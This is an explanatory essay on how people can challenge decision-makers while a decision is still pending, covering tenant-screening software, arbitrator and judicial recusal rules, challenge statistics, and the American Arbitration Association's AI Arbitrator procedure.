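# Challenging an AI decision-maker while it is still deciding

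## What it means to challenge a decision-maker before it has finished

Landlords, insurers, employers and government offices use software to decide, or to help their staff decide, who gets a flat, a treatment, an interview or a benefit. People who think the software has treated them wrongly can often complain, but usually only once there is a decision, not while the software is still working on the case. Courts have long let parties object to a judge in the middle of a case, and arbitration bodies let them object to an arbitrator. Whether people can object to software in the same way depends largely on who they are and what the software is deciding.

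### A tenant with somebody else's record

A woman applies to rent a flat in an American city. The landlord passes her name to a tenant-screening company, whose software collects credit, court and rental records and returns a score or a recommendation to accept or refuse. According to Shelterforce (2025), a housing magazine, most landlords use some screening technology, and the share could be as high as 90 percent. In this woman's case, the software has attached the criminal record of another woman with the same surname.

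Loose matching makes it easy to mistake one person for another. The National Consumer Law Center's *Digital Denials* (2023) describes matching rules, revealed in a federal enforcement action against the company RealPage, that required an exact match only on last name and an approximate match on first name, middle name and date of birth. The Center also surveyed attorneys, tenant advocates and housing counselors, and 43% of those who answered the question said they had seen a stranger's criminal record become a barrier to housing for a client.

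A renter can do a little before applying. *Tenant Background Checks and Your Rights*, a guide from the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, advises renters to give their full name and date of birth, ask what information the landlord uses, and check their own credit and housing-court records. At least one screening company lets renters review and comment on their data before they apply, according to *Rental Housing* (2025), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

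She can do more after a refusal, when the landlord must tell her that the report counted against her and name the company that wrote it. She then has 60 days to ask for a free copy of the report, and if she disputes an entry, the company must investigate within 30 days.

It is in between, with the application open, that she is weakest. On paper she has a right even then. The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* obliges a reporting agency to reinvestigate, free of charge, any item that a consumer disputes, and that duty doesn't wait for a refusal. But she has to know which agency to write to. In the renter survey behind TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing* (2024), 3% of respondents could name a screening or reporting company, while 76% gave the name of their landlord or property manager instead. And the duty falls on the agency, so the landlord can carry on. Asked what landlords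 do when a tenant raises a dispute during a pending application, 86% of the respondents to the National Consumer Law Center said they had seen them ignore it and reject the tenant or let the flat to someone else. When a correction did come through, 66% had seen it come too late, with the flat already gone. (These are shares of advocates who had seen a thing happen, not shares of disputes, and legal-aid lawyers mostly meet the applicants for whom things went badly.)

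An American job applicant is better placed than a tenant. The FTC tells employers that they must give applicants a copy of the report before rejecting them based on it. The same federal statute governs both kinds of report, so tenants get later notice because lawmakers chose it, not because it was technically necessary.

She is an *affected party*, meaning a person or group whose rights, money, work or care depend on the decision, whether or not they use the system themselves. *Standing* is a recognised right to bring a challenge that someone must answer. She has standing against the screening company over the accuracy of her file, but that statute gives her none against the landlord's choice to use this software to assess her. She can object to that choice, but he doesn't have to answer. A *mid-process challenge* is one made after the decision-maker has begun work and before its decision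 takes final effect. This includes a challenge to a refusal that the landlord could still reverse while the flat is empty.

### "This answer is wrong" and "this system should not decide"

Suppose she does reach someone who will listen. She might appeal the result by saying that the record belongs to another woman and asking for a new score based on the right data. Or she might say that software that matches people by surname shouldn't be screening her at all, because hers is common. That is a challenge to the decision-maker, and it stands even if the software would have approved her by luck.

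Challenging a decision and challenging the decision-maker require different evidence. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) separates contesting a decision from *recourse*, where the person accepts the verdict and changes something about herself, such as paying off a debt, to get a better one. In the paper's setup, a system uses the recorded data about a person, x̃, to estimate the probability p̂(x̃) that she will pay, and approves her if the estimate exceeds a threshold τ. If she can prove that her true data are x, and the system would have decided differently on x, the decision should be overturned. This argument assumes that the model itself is correct. The paper defends the assumption on the ground that a decision-maker who denied it would be questioning the model it relies on. That is a reasonable defense, but it means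 that an appeal over wrong data relies on the system's authority, so someone who rejects the system as a judge needs a different argument.

One candidate is in the same paper. Developers could have trained many models of about equal accuracy from a single dataset by changing incidental choices such as the random seed. Suppose 70 of 100 such models would refuse the tenant and 30 would accept her. Whichever answer her data warrant, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so the landlord's model has at least about a 30% chance of being wrong about her. This calculation assumes accurate data, so it would not help her until someone had removed the stranger's conviction. Freiesleben and colleagues offer this argument as a reason to overturn a decision, but somebody could run the calculation while the application is still open, and a split that wide looks like a decent reason to take the case away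 from the software.

### Removal, replacement, a pause, an inspection

*Removal* takes the system off the case. Lawyers use the term *recusal*, or disqualification, when a decision-maker leaves a case because of bias, a conflict of interest or unfitness, whether on its own initiative or at a party's request. For the tenant, removal would mean that the landlord sets the score aside. Removal can look much like opting out, but a person opts out before the case opens, typically without having to give a reason and without having seen how the system would handle her. Removal normally requires a ground, which she often discovers only because the work has started.

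*Replacement* gives the same case to a different decision-maker, such as a leasing manager who reads the file or a second screening company. Unlike someone who opts out and has the alternative from the beginning, a person who asks for a replacement gets it partway through, so someone has to decide how much of the earlier work to keep. Replacement changes little if the manager who takes over can see the old score.

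A *pause*, known in law as *suspensive effect*, puts everything on hold until someone has ruled on the challenge. Opting out involves no pause because nothing is running yet.

An *inspection*, or *party-triggered audit*, is a test of the system that the affected party can start herself, rather than one that the operator or a regulator chooses to hold. It leaves the system on the case for the time being, whereas an opt-out would leave the system untested. Freiesleben and colleagues propose a modest form called what-if access, in which the person submits a limited set of alternative inputs and sees the model's output for each. Our tenant would submit her file with the conviction removed.

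Each of these powers is much less useful without the others. Removing a decision-maker without replacing it leaves nobody to decide, and an inspection that takes 30 days doesn't help a renter if the flat is let in three. A renter who opts out of all screening may have very few landlords left to apply to.

### Why act early, and why not

Some harm cannot be undone, as with the flat. This can include the harm of having to submit to the wrong judge at all. The US Supreme Court accepted this in *Axon v. FTC*, decided 9–0 on April 14, 2023, according to SCOTUSblog's *Axon Enterprise, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*. Two parties facing agency proceedings argued that the agencies' structure was unconstitutional, and the Court agreed that they could take this claim to a district court without waiting. They complained of an "illegitimate proceeding, led by an illegitimate decisionmaker", in the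 words quoted by Stevens & Lee's *Supreme Court Unanimously Rules in Favor of Axon*. According to a summary on JD Supra, the Court reasoned that this is a "here-and-now injury" that no appeal can repair once the proceeding is over. The ruling covers constitutional claims against federal agencies and would not help a renter, but it shows why even a good appeal procedure does not fully address an objection to the decider.

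An automated decision-maker can also repeat the same mistake across many cases. A bad matching rule mixes up files wherever the company sells its reports, affecting far more people than a careless clerk who mixes up a few. In August 2020, a grading algorithm marked down nearly 40% of A-level results, the UK's school-leaving grades, all at once. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) includes this case. An early objection can spare people whose cases come later, provided that someone connects one person's complaint to the other cases. Proposals for user incident reports are meant to make that connection.

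People also want a hearing. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) draws on procedural justice research, which finds that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when they have had a say, the process looks neutral and they get reasons they can follow. On this account, an impartial review after the decision also helps, so the research supports a hearing of some kind more firmly than it supports an early one.

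However, early challenges cause delay, which also harms bystanders. While the tenant's dispute runs, the landlord goes without rent and the next applicant goes without an answer. A party can also use a right to stop the process simply to stall it. After *Axon*, Bilal Sayyed, a former director of policy planning at the FTC, predicted in TechFreedom's *Supreme Court Ruling Invites Further Challenges to Agency Adjudication Structures* that every company facing the agency's in-house court would now start with a constitutional challenge. This was a guess, but a party who expects to lose does gain from almost any procedure that delays the decision. An early challenger also has no result to point to, and her dispute may be unnecessary because the software might have approved her.

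### Who contests AI in practice

Pi and colleagues examined 43 real cases, drawn from an incident database, earlier research and the press, in which people made explicit demands of those who build, run or govern an AI system. According to the paper's case table, affected individuals took part in 26 of the cases but acted alone in only two: a customer who sued McDonald's over voiceprints, and a passenger whom Air Canada's chatbot had misinformed about a fare. In the other 24, they were joined by advocacy groups, unions and professional bodies, or regulators. People pressed their demands through lawsuits, complaints, protest and publicity. Hardly any of the cases involved a standing procedure for removing an AI system from a decision it had not yet finished.

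The closest thing to a mid-process challenge happened at Stanford's hospital in December 2020. An algorithm for allocating Covid vaccines had left front-line staff out of the first wave, and the hospital's residents (doctors in training) protested. Within days, embarrassment led Stanford to apologise, drop the algorithm and have people guide the allocation instead. The A-level students had their algorithm replaced almost as fast, when the government went back to grades assessed by teachers. Pi and colleagues attribute the speed to tangible harm, an obvious culprit and a cheap, readily available alternative.

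Cases take longer where those conditions are missing. Idaho residents sued in 2012 over a formula that set their Medicaid care budgets, and the state called the formula a trade secret. The plaintiffs then argued that they had had no meaningful chance to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they won a settlement that required a new tool. In March 2025 a court held the state's health department in contempt for its delays, and the work was still not finished in 2026.

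According to the paper, challenges to harm that hasn't happened yet tend to stall. Its examples are facial recognition in the São Paulo metro, Google's Nimbus contract with the Israeli government and the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. In all three, the demand also threatened something the institution badly wanted to keep, so it is hard to say whether the challenges stalled for that reason or because the harm hadn't happened yet. Early challenges succeeded in other cases from the same collection. In 2019, as a precaution, San Francisco banned its own agencies from using facial recognition. Missouri opened a new Medicaid eligibility algorithm to public review before using it, and held back the launch after legal-aid groups and an audit found systemic errors. This may be mostly because Missouri had invited comments, which gave early objectors somewhere to send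 their objections.

The collection is skewed towards disputes that made the news. A housing counselor from Massachusetts told the National Consumer Law Center that applicants who hit a dispute "usually give up and apply somewhere else", and people who do that do not appear in a study like this one.

### Six questions for any procedure

Procedures for challenging a decision-maker differ in six respects, and the tenant's case gives a poor but instructive answer on each.

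1. *Who may challenge?* The tenant may, over her own file. The statute gives her no say over the software as such.
2. *On what ground?* An inaccurate or incomplete entry. A crude matching rule counts only through the errors it produces in her report.
3. *By when?* She can dispute an entry at any time, but the notice that tells her whom to write to comes after the refusal.
4. *Who rules?* The screening company investigates its own file. On the flat itself it can be hard to find anyone: companies say that the landlord decides, and one housing provider, according to a lawsuit, told applicants that it took no appeals and could not override the result.
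5. *Does the process stop meanwhile?* Only if the landlord feels like waiting. In the National Consumer Law Center's survey, 17% of respondents had seen one do so.
6. *What follows if the challenge succeeds?* A corrected report. Just 18% had seen a landlord reconsider a tenant for the same flat after a correction, and 33% had seen one who still wouldn't have her.

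## Removing a human judge or arbitrator during a case

An arbitrator is a private person whom the parties to a dispute appoint to decide it in place of a court. (The American Arbitration Association now also offers an AI Arbitrator, with its own rules.) The parties usually agree to arbitrate in a clause of their contract, years before the dispute. A case has either one arbitrator or a panel of three, and each side normally names one member of the panel. Lawyers call the arbitrator or the panel the *tribunal* and its decision an *award*. Courts enforce awards, mostly without reviewing whether the tribunal got the facts or the law right. A party who doubts the arbitrator therefore can't count on an appeal and has good reason to object during the case.

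Many countries have copied their rules for such objections from the *Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration* (UNCITRAL, 2008). UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted the text in 1985 and amended it in 2006. The institutions that administer arbitrations also have their own rules. The ICC (International Chamber of Commerce) in Paris and the LCIA (London Court of International Arbitration) mainly handle business disputes. ICSID, the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, handles claims by foreign investors against states.

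### The Model Law, from disclosure to substitute

Article 12 requires anyone whom the parties approach about serving as arbitrator to disclose circumstances "likely to give rise to justifiable doubts as to his impartiality or independence". The duty continues throughout the case. If the arbitrator's law firm takes on one of the parties as a client in the sixth month, he must tell both sides without delay. The tenant with somebody else's record received no such notice before she was refused.

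The same phrase supplies the ground for removal. A party may challenge an arbitrator only if circumstances exist that give rise to justifiable doubts about his impartiality or independence, or if he lacks qualifications that the parties agreed on. Impartiality is a matter of attitude, of not leaning towards one side. Independence is a matter of ties, such as money, employment or family. The challenger doesn't have to prove that the arbitrator is biased, which would be close to impossible, but the doubts have to rest on circumstances that other people can examine. A party's own suspicion is not enough. (How the test would work on a language model, which has no clients or relatives, is much less clear.)

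Parties who helped choose an arbitrator can challenge that arbitrator only for reasons they learned after the appointment. This stops them from knowingly picking someone with a conflict and raising it only if the hearing goes badly.

Article 13 lets the parties design their own procedure, which they can do by adopting an institution's rules. Otherwise, a party has 15 days after learning that the tribunal is in place, or after learning of the troubling circumstance, to send the tribunal a written statement of its reasons. The arbitrator may then withdraw, or the other side may agree that he should go. Under Article 14, neither step implies that the complaint was valid, which makes it easier for an arbitrator to leave without contesting the challenge.

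If a challenged arbitrator does not step down and the other party supports him, the tribunal rules on the challenge. The article does not exclude him from that decision, so he helps decide whether he is fit to sit, and a sole arbitrator decides alone. This would be hard to defend without outside review, but a party whose challenge is rejected has 30 days from notice of the rejection to take it to a court or another authority that the country has designated. The court's ruling cannot be appealed. The parties cannot waive this outside review by agreement, and it remains available even if they have agreed on a different first stage.

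While the request is before the court, the tribunal, "including the challenged arbitrator, may continue the arbitral proceedings and make an award." Because continuing is optional, a tribunal can also wait if it thinks the challenge is serious.

When an arbitrator leaves, Article 15 calls for a substitute appointed under the same rules as the original arbitrator. If the claimant named the arbitrator who left, the claimant names the replacement. The article doesn't specify how much of the earlier work the new tribunal must redo. Under ICC's *2026 Arbitration Rules* (2026), the reconstituted tribunal decides this after inviting the parties to comment. If the ICC removes an arbitrator after the last hearing or the last main submissions, whichever comes later, it can let the remaining arbitrators finish the case instead of appointing a replacement.

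### Who rules, and whether the case stops

In ICC cases, the ICC Court decides whether to remove an arbitrator, and the arbitrator has no vote. The Court is an administrative body that does not decide the disputes themselves. According to ICC (2026), it has 191 members from 119 jurisdictions. A party must file its challenge within 30 days of being notified of the appointment or learning the facts behind the challenge, whichever is later. The arbitrator, the other party and the rest of the tribunal may comment in writing before the Court rules. Its decision is final under the ICC's rules, but in a country that follows the Model Law, a party whose challenge fails can still go to a judge.

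The ICC also changed its disclosure rules in June 2026 to bring conflicts out earlier. Each party must now submit a list of people and entities that it thinks the arbitrators should check for connections, and explain why. According to ICC (2026), an arbitrator who is unsure whether to disclose something should disclose it, and a disclosure doesn't by itself establish a lack of independence or impartiality. The threshold for disclosure is deliberately low and covers anything that might call the arbitrator's independence into question "in the eyes of the parties", including things that would never justify removal.

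At ICSID, the other two arbitrators decide the challenge. If they disagree, or if the challenge targets a majority of the tribunal, the chair of ICSID's governing council, who is the president of the World Bank, decides instead. The party has 21 days to file its proposal to disqualify, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Amended ICSID Arbitration Rules Enter Into Force*. The ICSID treaty's wording sets a narrower ground than the Model Law's because it requires a "manifest" lack of the necessary qualities.

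ICSID and the Model Law differ most on whether a challenge pauses the case. At ICSID, filing a proposal to disqualify an arbitrator suspends the proceeding, except to the extent that the parties agree to continue. The challenger does not have to show that the challenge has any merit to obtain the suspension. ICSID's *Disqualification and Removal of Arbitrators* sets out this rule for cases under its Additional Facility, which handles disputes outside the ICSID treaty, and the main 2022 arbitration rules contain the same provision. The ICC Rules have no provision on suspension, so the tribunal decides whether to pause the case.

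English courts, like the Model Law, allow an arbitration to continue while a party challenges the arbitrator. Mondaq's *No tactical timeout* describes a case in which a party asked the court to halt several LCIA arbitrations while it challenged the arbitrator and some of his procedural orders. The court refused because Parliament had given it no express power to halt them, and it took that omission as a deliberate choice to protect arbitrations from tactical delay.

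If a case continues while a court considers a challenge to the arbitrator, the parties may pay for weeks of hearings before an arbitrator whom the court then removes. If the case pauses, even a hopeless challenge delays the other side and can cost it money. A pause makes more sense when the court will rule quickly and when continuing would cause irreparable harm.

### Fifty days in the Buried Hill case

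A recent ICSID case shows the steps in order. On 12 August 2025, ICSID registered a claim by Buried Hill over its investment in a Caspian Sea oil field, according to italaw's *Buried Hill Serdar Limited v. Turkmenistan, Registration of the Request for Arbitration* (2025). The company said that Turkmenistan had encouraged the investment with promises and then shut it out of the field. It was already pursuing Turkmennebit, a Turkmen state oil concern, in a separate ICC arbitration about the same field. Turkmenistan appointed to the ICSID tribunal Philippe Sands, a London barrister and law professor who was already sitting in the ICC case.

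Buried Hill was the claimant in both cases, so it could find the conflict without a disclosure. The 21 days run from the day the tribunal was complete or the day the party knew or should have known the facts, whichever is later. A party that spots a problem when an arbitrator is appointed can therefore wait until all three arbitrators are in place.

Buried Hill's proposal to disqualify Sands is dated 23 December 2025, according to Transnational Dispute Management's *Buried Hill Serdar Limited v Turkmenistan* (2026). Aceris Law's *Buried Hill* (2026) reports that all three factual witnesses from the ICC case were due to testify again at ICSID, as were the experts who wrote two of the three expert reports, and that the ICC hearing would probably come first. Buried Hill argued that Sands would form impressions there that could influence him without his noticing, and that he would know things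 his two ICSID colleagues could not assess.

Turkmenistan replied that the cases involved different respondents, laws and claims. It said any information gap could be closed, because Buried Hill had the same lawyers in both cases and the ICC record could go before the ICSID tribunal. Sands saw no need to resign. He said that experienced arbitrators often meet similar facts, and that judging a witness on one issue does not determine how an arbitrator will judge the same witness on another.

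The other two arbitrators accepted the proposal on 11 February 2026, fifty days after it was dated. They held that an appearance of bias is enough if it would be evident or obvious to a reasonable third party, and that the overlap between the cases met that standard. They did not find that Sands was biased, and they rejected the idea that sitting in parallel cases is disqualifying in itself. Handing over the ICC record would not have solved the problem, because it could not show how the witnesses had come across under questioning or what Sands's ICC colleagues would tell him about them in private deliberations. The arbitrators concluded that these concerns outweighed Turkmenistan's freedom to choose its arbitrator.

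The reasoning goes a little beyond ordinary bias, because much of the problem was that one of the three decision-makers would have had evidence that neither the parties nor his colleagues could test.

Turkmenistan then got to choose the replacement, since ICSID fills a vacancy by the method used for the original appointment. If nobody fills the seat within 45 days of ICSID's notice of the vacancy, the chair of the governing council appoints someone. If ICSID had sent that notice on the day of the ruling, the deadline would have been 28 March 2026. The case stays suspended until the substitute is in place and then resumes where it left off, though the new arbitrator can have any part of a hearing held again. There can't have been much to repeat in this case, because Buried Hill must have brought its challenge within three weeks of the tribunal's formation. It had known of the overlap from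 the start, so its 21-day limit for bringing a challenge must have begun then.

### Judges, with reasons and without

Litigants in court don't choose their judge, so they have had no earlier chance to keep out one they distrust. In the US federal courts, section 455 of title 28 of the US Code requires a judge to step aside "in any proceeding in which his impartiality might reasonably be questioned" and in specific listed situations, such as personal bias, earlier work as a lawyer on the same matter, or a financial interest in the case, however small. The parties can waive the general ground once the judge has explained it on the record, but they cannot waive the listed ones. Judges are supposed to step aside without being asked. If a party files a motion, the same judge usually decides it, subject to review by a higher court.

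Under 28 U.S.C. § 144, a party in a federal trial court may file a sworn statement that the judge is personally biased, giving the facts and reasons for that belief. If the statement is timely and sufficient, the judge "shall proceed no further therein" and another judge takes over. The challenged judge decides whether the statement is sufficient, but the Supreme Court held in *Berger v. United States* (1921) that the judge must take the stated facts as true and may consider only whether they would amount to bias. Courts have read the sufficiency requirement strictly. A party may file only one such statement per case, and its lawyer must certify that it is made in good faith.

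During a case, a litigant mostly sees the judge's rulings and manner, which are rarely grounds for removal. In *Liteky v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that rulings alone almost never justify recusal. Opinions that a judge forms from the evidence don't either, unless they reveal favouritism or hostility so deep that fair judgment would be impossible. Arbitration is similar. Mondaq's *LCIA releases arbitration challenge decisions* reports that challenges to an arbitrator's procedural decisions typically fail, as do attempts to reargue the merits as a complaint about bias. These limits are reasonable, because otherwise every party who lost a motion could ask for a new judge. But they also make it very hard to remove a decision-maker midway for being bad at the job if they have no improper ties.

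Section 170.6 of California's Code of Civil Procedure lets a party remove a judge by motion, without stating facts that show prejudice. The party or its lawyer only has to swear to a belief that the judge is prejudiced and that a fair trial before that judge is impossible. No one checks whether the belief is true. If the motion is in order and on time, the judge must hand over the case.

Each side can normally remove only one judge this way. In a civil case where one judge handles everything from the start, a party generally has 15 days to do so from notice of the assignment, or from its own first appearance if that comes later. The right ends once the trial has begun, or once the judge has decided a contested question of fact that bears on the merits. A California litigant can therefore remove a judge without giving a reason, but only before learning much about how that judge will handle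 the case. Anyone who wants a judge removed later has to give reasons, as in federal court.

Some lawyers use the right to shop for a friendlier judge. In *Solberg v. Superior Court* (1977), San Francisco prosecutors had repeatedly used section 170.6 against a judge after she ruled against them in prostitution cases. The California Supreme Court recognised that parties abuse the right but upheld the statute. A prosecutor's office that removes the same judge from case after case is effectively punishing her for her rulings, and the one-removal limit doesn't prevent this because it applies to each case separately. But the procedure is quick, avoids a hearing about the judge's character, and protects a party that genuinely fears bias but cannot prove it.

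These procedures assume that another judge can take the case. When none can, the *rule of necessity* allows a disqualified judge to hear it. The leading American case is *United States v. Will* (1980), in which federal judges sued because Congress had cancelled their pay increases. Every federal judge had a stake in the outcome, including the Supreme Court justices who heard the case. The Court held that section 455 had not abolished the rule. It traced the rule to 1430, when the Chancellor of Oxford was allowed to judge a case to which he was a party because no law provided for another judge.

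The rule of necessity lets a judge with a conflict of interest hear a case, but only as long as nobody else can take it. The judge still has a stake in the result, but the rule treats a hearing before a conflicted judge as better than no hearing. Arbitration seldom needs the rule, because an appointing body can look for a substitute almost anywhere.

### How often challenges succeed

ICSID's *Decisions on Disqualification* lists 128 decisions from 100 cases between June 1982 and February 2026. Arbitrators or the chair upheld eight of the proposals to disqualify and declined 119, and the list gives no outcome for the remaining one. ICSID had registered 1,085 cases by the end of 2025 (ICSID, 2026), so roughly one in eleven has produced at least one ruling on a challenge.

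According to CIS Arbitration (2026), parties brought 32 challenges to arbitrators under the LCIA's own rules from 2017 to 2022, a period with 1,864 new cases, and one succeeded. They brought another seven in the 55 arbitrations the LCIA serviced under UNCITRAL's rules or ad hoc arrangements, and one of those succeeded. Enyo Law's *LCIA publishes 2024 casework report* lists ten challenges in 2024, all rejected, and 318 new arbitrations under the LCIA's rules. The ICC received 38 challenges in 29 cases in 2025 and accepted two.

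| Institution and period | Cases | Challenges | Challenges per 100 cases | Upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICSID, 1982 to February 2026 | 1,085 registered by end of 2025 | 128 decisions | 11.8 | 8 |
| ICC, 2025 | 881 new | 38 | 4.3 | 2 |
| LCIA Rules, 2017–2022 | 1,864 new | 32 | 1.7 | 1 |
| LCIA, UNCITRAL and ad hoc cases, 2017–2022 | 55 | 7 | 12.7 | 1 |
| LCIA, 2024 | 318 new | 10 | 3.1 | 0 |

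The rates are only roughly comparable. ICSID's figure counts decisions, so it leaves out challenges that ended before anyone ruled. Parties can also challenge an arbitrator in a case that began in an earlier year. The ICC's rate would be about half as high if measured against the 1,869 cases it had pending at the end of 2025.

The last column doesn't show how many arbitrators left because of a conflict, since many never get as far as an appointment. The LCIA credits its low numbers to its review of disclosures before appointment, and it doesn't count objections at that stage as challenges. The ICC also deals with early objections before it confirms an arbitrator, and 41% of the arbitrators it confirmed or appointed in 2025 had disclosed something beforehand, up from 31% in 2020. The much higher rate in the LCIA's UNCITRAL and ad hoc cases fits this explanation, but there were only 55 of those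 cases, and some parties may have come to the LCIA because they needed someone to rule on a challenge.

Other arbitrators resign. Six of the LCIA's 39 challenges ended without a formal decision because of resignations or withdrawals, according to Clifford Chance's *LCIA publishes third set of arbitrator challenge decisions* (2024). At the ICC in 2025, 35 of the 41 replacements made under the ordinary provision followed a resignation, and only one followed an accepted challenge. Some of those 35 arbitrators will have left because of illness or a new job, and others probably left because a challenge was coming, but the statistics don't distinguish between these reasons.

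Among challenges that reach a ruling, those based on documented ties succeed most often. Weil's *Litigation Trends 2025* (2025) finds that successful LCIA challenges typically involve clear and direct conflicts of interest. ICSID may have become slightly more willing to uphold challenges. It upheld five of 110 proposals to disqualify arbitrators before 2023 and three of 18 from 2023 on, but with numbers this small, one or two unusual cases could account for the change.

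### Challenges as a delaying tactic

ICSID is the institution most exposed to challenges that a party brings only to stall, because each proposal to disqualify an arbitrator suspends the case. Its list of decisions on these proposals includes eight in *ConocoPhillips v. Venezuela* between 2012 and 2022, and four in a dispute between a glass manufacturer and Venezuela between 2015 and 2017. All twelve proposals failed, and each interrupted the proceedings. Repeated failure doesn't prove bad faith, since new facts can come up in a case that lasts a decade.

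Short deadlines are the most common way to stop a party from saving up an objection until the week before the hearing. Depending on the rules, the party has 15, 21 or 30 days from learning the facts, or seven in the ICC's new highly expedited procedure, according to Aceris Law. Under the Model Law, the period starts when the party becomes aware of the circumstance, which gives parties a reason not to investigate. ICSID also counts from the day when the party should have known, which removes that incentive.

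Waiver reinforces the deadlines. Under Article 4 of the Model Law, a party that knows of a breach and carries on without objecting in time loses the right to object. The article covers only rules that the parties were free to change, so silence doesn't waive every defect. Where it applies, a party can't wait for the award and then complain about the arbitrator if it loses. The rule is fair only to people who know the facts and understand that they will lose the right to object if they stay silent. Parties to commercial arbitration generally do, since they have lawyers.

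The third defence is financial. When an ICSID tribunal divides the costs at the end of a case, it must consider how the parties behaved, including whether they kept the case moving. The party that defended the arbitrator may also have to pay, and in the Buried Hill case the two arbitrators postponed that question. The LCIA asks for an advance on costs, and one of the seven challenges in its UNCITRAL and ad hoc cases lapsed because nobody paid the advance.

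How much a cost order deters challenges depends on the sums at stake. The average dispute pending at the ICC at the end of 2025 was worth US$172 million, though the median was only US$14 million. In the largest cases, a few weeks of lawyers' fees is a modest price for a delay, so refusing to pause the case is likely to discourage a bad challenge more than a cost order would. But the risk of paying the other side's costs could keep a tenant with little money from raising even a good objection.

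## The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers arbitrations in the United States, designed its AI Arbitrator for small construction disputes, which can cost more to arbitrate than the claim is worth. Software drafts the award, and a human arbitrator edits and signs it. The service opened on 3 November 2025 for construction cases with two parties and no hearing, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) calls it the first AI tool that a major arbitral institution has used to generate awards, and reports that the AAA trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards.

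The service now also takes commercial disputes, but still only two-party, documents-only cases, according to the American Arbitration Association's main web page for it, *AI Arbitrator*. The association expects to expand eventually to consumer and employment cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026).

It is hard to tell how much people have used the AI arbitrator. Bridget McCormack, the association's chief executive, said requests had flooded in after the launch, according to a press report quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026). But the association's web page advertises "early results" on speed and cost without giving the number of cases they are based on.

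### From filing to signature

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February 2026, set out the procedure. The claimant files online and pays $2,500, which covers the association's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The other side has 10 business days to agree to use the service. If it refuses, the claimant gets the money back, and a case that the parties had already agreed to bring to the association goes to ordinary arbitration.

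If both parties agree, they take turns filing arguments and evidence, with 10 business days for each round. The software summarises each party's filings, and that party can correct the summary. The software then produces an account of the whole case, with a timeline and the key issues, and both parties can comment on it. The human arbitrator can see their comments, according to the American Arbitration Association's *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*.

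From then on, the parties see nothing until the final award. The law firm Dechert writes that the human arbitrator reads the summary and the comments, directs the software to write a legal analysis and a draft award, and then revises the draft. The rules allow the human to approve, edit or rewrite any part of it. The parties see neither the analysis nor the draft, according to the association's web page.

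Under Rule 7, the software also selects the one human arbitrator who reviews its work, from the association's national roster, and selects a successor if that person leaves. The rules don't give the selection criteria, so a party can't check how the software made its choice, though there is no particular reason to think that it favours lenient reviewers.

### Objecting to the human and objecting to the software

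Rule 7 treats the human much like any other arbitrator, with a duty to disclose possible conflicts throughout the case. A party may object because of bias, a lack of independence, a failure to act diligently and in good faith, or any other ground for disqualification under the applicable law.

The rule is unusually generous to a party that objects, because it says the association "will remove the human Arbitrator". Read literally, the rule doesn't require anyone to decide whether the objection is justified. California litigants have a similar power over judges, but each side can normally use it only once and only early in the case. Rule 7 has no deadline and no limit on the number of objections. Since only the association may interpret its rules, it could interpret them to require that an objection be genuine, and it would probably have to if a party kept having arbitrators removed.

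No rule provides for an objection to the AI.

| | Objecting to the human arbitrator | Objecting to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who may challenge? | Either party | Nobody, though both parties may comment on the AI's summaries |
| On what ground? | Bias, lack of independence, lack of diligence or good faith, or a ground in the applicable law | None listed |
| By when? | No deadline stated | Comments are due in the feedback stage |
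| Who rules? | The association, which removes the arbitrator | The association or the human arbitrator, if either chooses to take the matter up |
| Does the process stop? | No rule, but nobody can sign an award until a new arbitrator is in place | Only if both parties agree to a pause |
| What follows? | The AI selects another human | Nothing guaranteed |

Under Rule 10, a case leaves the platform if the parties agree, if it involves more than two parties, or if the association decides that it doesn't fit. A party who wants to leave without the other's agreement therefore has to persuade the association. Rule 3 allows the association or the human arbitrator to step in and review or direct the AI "as needed", and Rule 1 allows either of them to decide what to do when the rules don't cover a situation. The party can ask them to use these powers, but neither has to answer, so she has no standing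 to challenge the AI.

### A missing exhibit

Suppose a drywall subcontractor claims $40,000 for extra work on a hotel, and the contractor replies that nobody authorised it. The subcontractor files an email, Exhibit 14, in which the contractor's site manager approved the work. The AI's summary of the case discusses her other exhibits but leaves out the email.

She should first check that the email is in the record. The AI and the human arbitrator consider only the parties' submissions, and a document that she attached when she opened the case doesn't count unless she selects it again for her submission. If she forgot, the AI made no mistake. She could still have included the email with her reply, but she has no right under the rules to add evidence once the rounds of filing are over.

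If the email was in her submission, the feedback stage is her best chance to correct the omission. She can write that the summary omits Exhibit 14 and explain why it matters. A careful arbitrator will open the exhibit, and that will often solve the problem. But no rule requires a corrected summary or a reply to her comment, so she won't know whether anyone has acted on it.

She might also doubt the software more generally, because if it missed the most important email in the file, it may have misread other things she hasn't noticed. She might prefer a person to start again from the documents, but that requires the consent of the contractor, who benefits from the omission. A pause also requires the contractor's consent, and can last up to 30 days, or longer if both sides agree. She could make the decent argument to the association that a file the software can't read properly isn't suitable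 for the platform, but the association both runs the software and decides whether she is right.

She could remove the human arbitrator much more easily, by alleging a lack of diligence. This would be strange, because the human is the one who can correct the AI. The AI would choose the replacement, and the rules don't require the new arbitrator to have the summary redone.

After the feedback stage, the arbitrator normally has five business days to issue the award. If the draft award also leaves out the email, the subcontractor can't point this out because she can't see the draft. A month before the launch, Lisa Renee Pomerantz asked on the website of ACR-GNY (2025), a New York dispute-resolution group, whether parties could comment on the draft, since their comments could help the human reviewer. The association decided not to allow this. Parties who saw a draft might try to reargue the whole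 case, which would take time and money, but a right to list exhibits missing from the draft would add only a day or two.

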